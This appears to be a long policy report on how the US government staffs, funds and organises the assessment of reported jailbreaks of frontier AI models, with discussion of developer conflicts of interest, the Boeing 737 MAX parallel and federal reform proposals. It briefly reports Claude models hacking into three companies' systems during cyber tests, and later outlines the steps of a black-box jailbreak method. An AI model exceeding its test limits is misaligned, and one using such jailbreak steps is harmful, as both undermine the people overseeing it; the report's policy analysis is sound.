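The government dismissed many technologists in 2025, in cuts led by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office. It then began recruiting others through a programme called the US Tech Force. In January 2026 Rep. Suhas Subramanyam asked Kratsios how he reconciled the two and said technologists were "very nervous about working in government", as Government Executive (2026) reported. Kratsios replied that the dismissals and the new programme were "separate issues".

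A candidate deciding whether to leave a well-paid job has to consider both pay and job security, even if they are separate policies. If a government recently dismissed similar staff, the salary it offers is worth less, because the candidate can't rely on receiving it for long.

CAISI's employment terms add to the risk. NIST may require a recruit to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the recruit receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". In deciding, the agency may consider its own needs and organisational goals as well as the recruit's performance.

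Governments have good reasons to make bad recruits easy to remove, but the rule could discourage safety testers from reporting unwelcome findings, such as that a jailbreak that alarms senior officials gives an attacker nothing new. No public evidence shows that anyone at CAISI has lost a job for reporting such a finding. A candidate might still worry about it, because the White House removed Collin Burns as director after four days.

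### What the government has tried

NIST hired for the CAISI post under direct-hire authority, which federal agencies can use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It lets managers choose a qualified applicant without rating and ranking all the applicants or giving preference to veterans. BIS uses the same authority for engineers. Direct hiring removes steps that may have little to do with breaking AI models, but the pay ceiling, background checks and ethics rules still apply. It is hard to judge how much time this saves because neither agency routinely publishes how long such posts stay vacant or how many people turn down an offer.

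NIST also has its own pay system, with five broad bands instead of the General Schedule's 15 grades. A manager can offer a strong recruit a salary high in the band without justifying a particular grade, and can base later increases on performance. This flexibility is most useful for early-career staff, who have room to rise before they reach $197,200. UK AISI's technical allowance goes further, more than doubling some specialists' base pay. At the lowest level in the red-team advertisement, it raises pay from a base salary of £39,850 to between £65,000 and £75,000.

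Federal law also permits recruitment bonuses and, with special approval, salaries above the normal ceiling for a small number of critical posts. These options would suit CAISI if it needed two or three exceptional people, but they are a clumsy way to pay an entire team.

The tours of duty that Kratsios favours already exist in a modest form, since NIST can extend the CAISI appointment to a maximum of four years. Fixed terms appeal to researchers who want to serve but don't want a career in government. They also bring in people with recent experience of a fast-changing field. But they require constant recruitment. A centre with 30 specialists on four-year terms would have to replace seven or eight a year to stay the same size, or 15 a year if the terms were two years. Each departure would also take away knowledge of past tests unless the centre kept good records.

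The US Tech Force aims to bring private-sector technologists into government more broadly. In September The Jerusalem Post's *US government to use AI virtual agents* reported that officials would test AI interviewers on Tech Force applicants, eight months after the programme began. Automated interviews might shorten the first stage of hiring, but they cannot shorten a clearance investigation. A recruit who is good at modernising government software may also know nothing about attacking a safeguard classifier.

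Secondment, in which a company or university lends an employee to the government, avoids the pay ceiling if the lender keeps paying the salary. UK AISI's advertisement lists secondment as one way to join. An employee lent by a frontier developer brings current expertise but also a conflict of interest.

### How much of the shortage pay explains

BIS and CAISI belong to the same department and have the same pay ceiling, and a senior engineer at BIS can earn as much as a senior tester at CAISI. Pay therefore cannot explain why CAISI employs people who attack models while BIS has no known model testers. CAISI recruited for that skill, whereas BIS mainly recruited people to analyse goods and technology for export decisions.

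The Bureau of Industry and Security may be starting to recruit more widely. One vacancy there for senior engineers lists AI model development and performance evaluation among the technologies they should follow, alongside chips, encryption, cloud services and lasers. Someone with such broad duties is unlikely to be an expert jailbreaker, but they might know enough to question the testers' results.

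The comparison between CAISI and UK AISI also suggests that the total money for posts matters more than the salary for each one. Their top salaries differ by only about 2% at $1.33 to the pound, but UK AISI's budget is several times larger. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so £145,000 may compete better with local offers than $197,200 does in the United States. UK AISI probably also benefits from hiring foreign researchers.

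Some senior researchers have accepted CAISI's lower pay. Paul Christiano joined after leading research at OpenAI, and Burns was willing to leave Anthropic to become director. Their choices are little evidence of how many others the pay deters, because people who turned down CAISI or never considered applying don't appear on its staff list. Those who accept may also have savings from earlier jobs that younger researchers lack. A centre that relied on such people could be excellent but unable to grow.

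The turnover at the top of CAISI is even weaker evidence about pay. The White House removed Burns, so a higher salary would not have kept him. Chris Fall had worked in government before, so he presumably knew what federal jobs paid when he took over. Other staff have reportedly left the centre, possibly because of pay, politics, the end of fixed terms or something else. Nobody outside can tell without exit interviews or at least a count of where people went.

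Research conditions can compensate for some of the difference in salary. Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* describes a similar competition for staff in Israel, where researchers also choose employers for their research problems, colleagues and computing power. Unlike a developer, a government testing body can offer the chance to examine unreleased models from several competing companies. The AI Security Institute promotes this in its advertisement, along with ample computing power and opportunities to publish.

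CAISI can offer comparable access to models, but in June officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments. That makes the job less attractive to researchers whose careers depend on publishing, and reversing the instruction would cost nothing. The administration had requested $5 million for 2027 for work that includes publishing evaluations of frontier models, according to the House Science Committee.

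Higher pay would probably help CAISI most in recruiting mid-career people who can already jailbreak a frontier model and haven't made a fortune from equity. It might also persuade some staff to stay for a second or third year, when they know the systems well and can train others. CAISI needs only dozens of such people, so it doesn't have to outcompete industry for AI graduates in general. Even a few more accepted offers could noticeably improve its capacity.

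Higher pay would not let BIS appoint foreign researchers, and it would do little about the requirement that former Anthropic employees stay out of Anthropic's cases. It also would not protect testers from removal or get a report to the officials making a decision.

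## Relying on developers, rivals and outside researchers

A government that cannot hire enough people to test jailbreaks has to rely on other people's tests. In June 2026, almost all the detailed evidence about Fable 5's jailbreak came from Amazon and Anthropic. Both companies employed skilled testers and had the prompts and outputs, but they also had billions of dollars at stake.

### Developers judging their own models

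Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement for its first public sale of shares. Eleven days later, it was telling officials that the jailbreak was minor. In November it proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Amazon's 14.7% stake would be worth $135 billion to $150 billion at that price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. That values the company at about $1 trillion, so news that lowered its value by 1% would cost shareholders about $10 billion, more than 600 times CAISI's budget for the year.

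Anthropic's assessment could be correct despite this interest. A company preparing a share sale also has a reason to be truthful, because US law lets investors sue over material misstatements in the registration statement. But an honest company can still choose tests that favour it. Anthropic published a comparison only for the tasks in Amazon's report, and a tester with no stake in the result would have had more reason to test harder tasks too.

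In September 2026, OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its own safety framework. That level is for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The label commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards, so the finding is easier to believe than a claim that a model is harmless. But OpenAI also benefits from the label, because customers can take it as a sign that the model is exceptionally good at security work.

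OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model against it and decided which safeguards were enough for release. An official could reasonably accept the company's word that the model is dangerous and still want somebody else to test the safeguards, because OpenAI benefits if they are judged sufficient.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and could invest another $20 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether or not it used them. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers and develops competing models. A Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) suggests that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales they handled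 in 2025.

These roles gave Amazon different reasons to want Fable 5 on or off the market.

| Amazon's role | Likely effect of a restriction on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Investor | A loss, if Anthropic's value falls |
| Cloud supplier | Little at first, because the minimum payments are fixed |
| Seller of Claude | Lost fees while the model is offline |
| Competitor | A gain, if customers switch to Amazon's models |
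| Operator of systems that hackers attack | A gain, if the jailbreak is dangerous |

Amazon probably stood to lose money overall. After the share sale, its holding would equal about 5% of its own market value, while any gain from customers switching models would be small unless the restriction lasted. This makes it more likely that Amazon's warning was sincere, but a sincere company can overestimate a danger, so it doesn't show whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. The Miami Herald reported that David Sacks vouched for the source as a trusted partner "of both Anthropic and the USG". Being a partner also gave Amazon its many interests in the matter.

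Nobody has established why Amazon ran the test. A source told Politico, according to Fortune, that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice and that it keeps those discussions private. The reason matters because officials can specify harder tasks and a comparison with other models when they commission a test, but not when they receive an unexpected warning based on a test already run.

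Anthropic was not free to treat Amazon as an ordinary critic either. It acknowledges in its prospectus that relying on a few partners and suppliers "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing power. Amazon had reported the June jailbreak of Anthropic's model, and both companies then helped draft the CJS scale, a standard for grading future jailbreaks.

### Capture by money and dependence on knowledge

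Economists call the underlying problem information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows more than the other. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), George Akerlof explained its effects with used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality falls and buyers lower their offers again.

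A developer with a harmless jailbreak is in the same position as someone trying to sell a good used car. An official who cannot test the developer's assurances cannot distinguish them from those of a developer hiding a serious jailbreak, and so will discount both. Amodei may have met this problem on the June calls, when he was arguing that the bypass was narrow. He could have made his claim more credible by letting a government laboratory or a rival rerun the tasks, but probably not within 90 minutes.

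Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) explains that a favourable rule may be worth a lot to each of a few companies while costing each member of the public very little. The companies therefore organise and offer politicians votes and money, and the public mostly doesn't notice. One favour Stigler lists is a rule that keeps out new competitors. A jailbreak standard could do this if it required every developer to monitor reports round the clock, as Anthropic plans to do, because large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. There is no public evidence that Anthropic wants the standard for this reason.

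An agency can also become biased towards an industry that has offered it nothing. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argued in "Complexity, Capacity, and Capture" (2013) that this happens when a subject is so complex that officials can learn it only from the companies they regulate. Rules on gifts, donations and later employment can limit the influence of money, but they don't help an honest official who has only the developer's explanation of why its classifier failed. That official needs colleagues who can check the explanation, or another source of information.

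The two problems can reinforce each other. In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, an agency may discover something about a company that the legislature does not know. The company then has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet, so the legislature has to make reporting at least as attractive to the agency as silence. A testing body that routinely publishes its results can conceal less, so a developer has less reason to reward it for silence. The June instruction that CAISI stop publishing its assessments removed some of that protection.

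Neither kind of capture describes the June 12 decision, in which officials overruled the developer. Dependence on the developer's knowledge became a greater concern later, when the government lifted the controls after a review in which Anthropic did much of the testing. Anthropic also committed at that time to lend staff and provide an unspecified amount of free computing power, both of which could deepen this dependence. It also offered to show officials its misuse reports before publication and to take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

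Free computing could let a centre as small as CAISI afford hundreds of trials. But if Anthropic could withdraw the computing after an unwelcome result, CAISI would have a reason to avoid offending the company. A fixed allocation, promised for several years and usable on any developer's models, would remove most of that pressure. An Anthropic engineer on loan to CAISI can explain an odd result in minutes, but may also steer the evaluators towards attacks the company already knows how to stop. CAISI could reduce this risk by choosing its attacks before the engineer arrives.

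### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades to help certify aircraft. It used to appoint the engineers at Boeing, and they reported directly to the agency. Under a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

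For each new aircraft, Boeing proposed how it would show that the design met safety rules. The FAA decided which parts of the work to keep and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers ran the tests, and its authorised employees checked the delegated parts and approved them on the government's behalf. The system worked only if the FAA could recognise which features were new or dangerous enough to need its own examination, and it often had to learn that from Boeing.

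The US Federal Aviation Administration failed to recognise the importance of MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

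An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how MCAS worked. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

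Better information would not have solved everything. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a repair. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

The closest parallel with jailbreaks is that the developer can decide which findings count as minor. If it files a finding as routine, the government may never look at it, much as Boeing's description of MCAS led the FAA to delegate work it might otherwise have kept. A developer's safeguard staff can also face pressure like that on the authorised employees if they have to report a serious jailbreak days before a launch their managers want.

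The comparison is poor in other respects. The FAA had legal authority over the 737 MAX and chose to delegate some of it, while no US agency certifies AI models, so Anthropic judged its own safeguards by default. The FAA also had written standards. Under its guidance, a failure likely to destroy a large airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can set such a figure for a jailbreak with the same confidence, because a safeguard, unlike an aircraft sensor, faces attackers looking for the conditions under which it fails.

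Jailbreak claims are in one way easier to check than claims about MCAS, because any competent laboratory could give Amazon's prompts to GPT-5.5, while hardly anyone outside Boeing could have tested MCAS. The FAA also trusted Boeing too much, whereas critics of the June order think the government trusted Anthropic too little. The 737 MAX inquiries therefore cannot show that officials were right to dismiss Anthropic's assessment.

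### Why governments can't leave developers out

Developers know things about their models that outsiders can't find out on their own. In the June case, Anthropic could check which model had answered a prompt, find out why the classifier had let it through, and search past conversations for other people using the technique. Only Anthropic could repair the safeguard. Judging the threat without its help would have been slower and less accurate.

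Anthropic makes a similar argument by comparing itself to a large bank. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says that a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, which is why regulators station examiners inside the biggest banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, and it supports putting outside evaluators inside the company but not letting the company evaluate itself.

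Defenders of delegation in aviation also cite the amount of work involved, but this argument is much weaker for jailbreaks. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. IFP estimated that a fully funded CAISI would cost $84 million a year, less than a twentieth of Elwell's figure, and serious jailbreaks of frontier models are rare enough for a few dozen specialists to examine. The government needs developers for access and explanations, but it could afford to do most of the testing itself.

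### Contractors, rivals and independent researchers

People outside the developer can supply some of the missing scepticism, though they have interests of their own.

| Source | What it knows | Usual access | What it may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | Attack methods, often from work for several developers | Unreleased models, on terms set by contract | The next contract |
| Rival developer | How to build and break similar models | Public models, or more by agreement | Customers and reputation |
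| Bounty researcher | Unusual prompting techniques | The public model or a special test version | A payment, often larger for a more serious finding |
| Academic | Experimental methods, or a field such as virology | The public model | Publications, grants and free computing |
| Non-profit evaluator | Long experience of testing several companies' models | By agreement with the developer | Continued access, influence and donations |

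A contractor that depends on developers for its income has a reason not to alarm them, but also a reason to find something, since a client may doubt the value of a test that finds nothing. Irregular, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, therefore had mixed incentives when it reported serious flaws that the older GPT-5.5 could also partly find.

Independent testers are not always competent. Irregular misconfigured some of its cyber tests in 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* also describes a July incident in which Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An official who uses outside tests needs to know how the tester isolated the model and whether any of the tester's recent tests went wrong.

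Rivals have the skill, the computing power and a motive to look hard for flaws. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. Each had relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well in jailbreak tests aimed at their trained-in safeguards, and Anthropic found worrying results on misuse in two of OpenAI's models. Anthropic also rated two OpenAI models as well aligned as its own or better, so neither company was simply promoting itself.

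Such exchanges would be less reliable in a dispute like the one in June. If OpenAI had tested Fable 5 for the government, it could have gained customers by calling the jailbreak dangerous. It might also have called the jailbreak harmless, fearing that its own models would face the same treatment. A rival's working exploit is still good evidence because others can run it, but the rival's opinion of its severity deserves much less weight.

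Bounty programmes reach people whom no government or company would think to hire. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks. But Anthropic reviews the submissions, so the programme widens the search for jailbreaks without changing who grades them.

Academics can more easily publish a result that displeases a developer, but they usually see only the public model. Even calls for more independent testing can come from interested parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies, and its many contributors include Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that does such assessments. That is a reason to read the proposal with some care, though people who have done the work are also likely to know what it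 requires.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would be able to publish without the company's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

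Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. They received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three levels of access:

- **Limited:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started here with a review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
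- **Intermediate:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions.
- **Employee-like:** evaluators have similar publication rights and can work inside the company. Only METR has this level.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). That right is valuable because readers can't judge a redaction without knowing what was removed. It is also a concession, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

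Employee-like access would help with several problems in the June case. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, it had to take many of the company's answers on trust. Embedded staff can question engineers directly and read internal documents. If another report like Amazon's arrived, they could check how many times Anthropic had run its comparison and whether the company had left out a task on which Fable 5 did better.

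Outside researchers could not do the whole assessment. METR has no access to customer data, so it cannot see who has been using a jailbreak, which is one of the main things a threat analyst would want to know. Anthropic also withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. METR's team cannot share its work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, which limits leaks but makes it harder to consult a specialist.

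Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that keeping up with internal documents would take most of the six-person METR team's capacity, and that important matters would go unreviewed. He sells security services and may favour bigger audits, but the workload supports his argument. Assessing a single jailbreak can take hundreds of trials and experts in a particular field, and METR's team has to cover all of Anthropic's main risks.

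Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. An evaluator who is too critical might lose access, or see the next company choose someone else. METR does have more freedom to publish its findings than a bank examiner, whose reports are normally confidential. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Those conditions address financial influence, but an organisation whose work is testing frontier models still depends on the companies for access.

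In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as part of future legislation. A legal requirement could make it harder for a company to dismiss an evaluator, especially one it did not appoint.

### Safeguards for borrowed judgement

Disclosure is the easiest protection. Anyone who gives the government a jailbreak assessment could state who asked for it, who paid for it, and which investments or contracts connect them with the developer and its rivals. Amazon would have needed perhaps an hour to do this on June 11. Officials would have learned that Amazon was both an investor in the developer and a competitor, and might have asked someone else to repeat the test.

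Disclosure only shows officials where to be careful, so they also need a second party to repeat the work. Suppose two testers would each mistake a dangerous jailbreak for a harmless one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same incomplete record or the same client's explanation, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and both may be wrong close to 20% of the time. The second tester should get the original prompts and outputs, choose some of its own tasks, and record its result before seeing the first tester's conclusion.

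The money for this should come from a source the assessed company does not control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity for national security agencies, have secure facilities, and face restrictions on outside work, so they would not depend on developers for income. Their dependence on the government would matter in a case like June's, when a centre might have had to tell the Defense Department, its main customer, that senior officials had overreacted.

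A levy on all developers could also pay for testing, but only if the companies could not choose who received the money. In American bank supervision, for example, some federal supervisors depended on fees from the banks they oversaw, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to one with a reputation for being more lenient. A supervisor that can lose income when a bank leaves has a reason to be lenient even if no bank asks.

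Researchers who report flaws also need protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a developer from suing a researcher or closing their account. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or close their accounts. Employees need protection against losing their jobs. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended aviation whistleblower protections to manufacturers' staff and prohibited interference with employees doing the FAA's work.

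Evaluators who hold confidential material also have to protect it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. The loss was modest because the models were public, but a stolen collection of working jailbreaks would give attackers techniques that developers had not yet blocked.

A shutdown like the one in June may discourage reporting. A researcher who uses Fable 5 to defend a hospital network and finds a minor jailbreak might keep quiet if reporting it could lead to everyone losing access to the model. Officials could reduce that fear by promising to have a finding reproduced and compared with other models before restricting anything, unless they have evidence that an attack is imminent.

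## Rules and proposals for handling the next reported jailbreak

By December 2026, no published federal rule required officials to reproduce a reported jailbreak before restricting a model. The White House had issued an executive order on frontier models, obtained a voluntary agreement from six companies and set up a task force. Members of Congress and researchers had proposed further measures. Most of these measures address problems related to jailbreaks, such as flaws in ordinary software or models that escape control, rather than jailbreaks themselves, so a warning like Amazon's could still reach a cabinet secretary by telephone.

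### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the restriction on Fable 5. Two of its provisions could matter when somebody reports a jailbreak.

One told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse finds and confirms software vulnerabilities, decides which to repair first and distributes patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities. The announcement does not mention jailbreaks, and the clearinghouse would have little role in handling one, because only the developer can repair a model's safeguards. It could still help speed up repairs to the systems a jailbroken model might attack. It is less clear how the government will pay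 for the clearinghouse. Treasury did not specifically request money for it for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The other provision created a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that this gives the decision to a defence and intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the Commerce Department. The order does not name CAISI, and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

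Under the order, developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The Center for AI Safety had described this as 30 days before general release. Officials complained in June that Anthropic had not honoured the order, but there is little support for that complaint in the text. Thirty days is a maximum, participation is voluntary, and officials had until August 1 to design the framework, so Anthropic had none to follow when it launched Fable 5 on June 9.

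The White House did not release the finished framework, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it closes three gaps the Congressional Research Service had identified in July: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short.

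The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new ones. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement. This did not contradict the order, because he relied on export law and another clause leaves agencies' existing powers intact. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue on the ground that officials ignored the order's process.

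### The delay of GPT-5.6

By then the administration had informally reviewed a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, and that CAISI was only peripherally involved. The article gives no test result, standard or reason for either decision.

Delaying GPT-5.6 probably did less harm than withdrawing Fable 5, because waiting for a new model hurts a company less than suddenly losing one it has built its security work around. That is a good reason to settle doubts before release. But few developers would defy officials who could restrict their next product, so a voluntary review can work much like the compulsory approval that the June 2 order says it does not authorise. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found a real problem in GPT-5.6, found nothing, or still disagreed about who should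 review it.

An early review also can't replace a procedure for jailbreaks found later. Government testers worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards within days.

### The accord and the task force

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four voluntary commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to run those controls, have an outside party assess them, and send the team's and the outside party's reports to an independent board committee. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

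After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. The board committees aim to meet by January 31, 2027, and minimum standards for internal controls are due the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Under these four commitments, findings go to a company's own board. An auditor might discover that a developer routinely underrates the severity of jailbreaks found by outsiders, but the commitments don't require anyone to tell the government. Amazon, which reported the June jailbreak, did not sign them.

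A less prominent sentence, in which the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, may matter more for jailbreaks. Those meetings would be an obvious place to adopt a common severity scale. Amodei has said that some cooperation between developers could breach antitrust law unless the government grants a waiver, and a lawsuit already accuses four of the six companies of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the sentence about meetings might serve as a waiver. A shared scale for grading jailbreaks is probably easier to defend in court than an agreement to slow down.

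Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence and previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as "not an AI researcher or technology executive". However, he can ask the intelligence agencies whether a foreign intelligence service wants what a jailbreak provides. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027.

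The force also plans a reporting channel, the only one of these federal systems that explicitly covers jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, will build the channel so that developers can warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

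Such a channel needs a threshold for what must be reported. Officials will get more reports than they can handle if every successful bypass counts, since the security vendor 0DIN alone claimed 11 working jailbreaks on Fable 5's first day. But if only serious ones count, the developer has to judge the severity of a jailbreak of its own model before deciding whether to report it. A workable rule might require a report whenever an outside tester and the developer disagree about severity, because a third opinion is most useful then. The company may also hesitate to send Michael unfinished findings about its own models, because he serves in the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

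It is still unclear who will test reported jailbreaks. Scott Kupor, another vice chair, wants the government to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Yet The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that the task force will focus less on assessing frontier capabilities than on standards drawn from existing criminal and civil law. Both are possible only if another body does the testing, presumably the Commerce Department's testing centre or the NSA. Lawyers also warn that legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

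The Justice Department set up its own task force on November 5 to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). Prosecutors could pursue someone who used a jailbreak in an attack, but too late to help officials decide whether to restrict the model.

### State reporting and audits

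California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law defines most of these incidents by injury, death or loss of control. Neither this law nor the EU's rules would usually cover a jailbreak that researchers demonstrate in a laboratory.

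Legislators in California and Illinois have also turned to independent audits. A periodic audit can show whether a developer repeats its tests, keeps records and takes outsiders' reports seriously. Those practices would improve the evidence in the next dispute, but audits are too slow to assess a newly reported jailbreak. States also cannot stop the Commerce Department from using federal export powers.

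### What reformers want to add

Only CNAS has proposed a full procedure for jailbreaks. Under its proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the technique and its variants, test it on other companies' models and grade its severity. They would then brief the rest of the government and approve a public account that gives attackers as little help as possible. The response would depend on the severity grade.

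The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, published in February 2026, shows why this would be useful. Attackers normally learn little from a refusal, because it doesn't show how close they came. The new method randomly distorts a batch of forbidden prompts until some get through. The attacker then changes the attack text to raise the share that succeeds, and removes the distortion step by step while keeping that share high, until the undistorted prompts get through too. The method doesn't require access to the model's internal workings. An official who had followed this research would have expected new bypasses of every developer's models in June, and would have been less likely to treat one as evidence of unusual carelessness at Anthropic.

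The CNAS plan does not set deadlines, give the developer a right to reply or specify which official makes the final decision. The plan also needs staff. H.R. 9363, Rep. Jay Obernolte's bill, would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's 2026 appropriation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, FedScoop reported. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

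Besides uncertainty about the centre's needs, a House rule may have led Obernolte to withdraw his amendment for the roughly $100 million a year he thinks the centre will need. Transformer, describing what appears to be the same bill, reports that the rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was then $20 million. If so, a better estimate of the centre's needs would not have been enough to raise the figure.

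The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. Moving it to the War Department would bring it closer to people who study adversaries, but would also make it harder to employ foreign researchers and publish results.

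A larger draft by Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and let the centre license independent organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire one, though they could ignore its recommendations. The draft had not been introduced by July and had already lost most of its Democratic support over a clause overriding state laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

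The Federation of American Scientists wants to fix the June 2 order instead. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards, while cleared officials keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner with early access.

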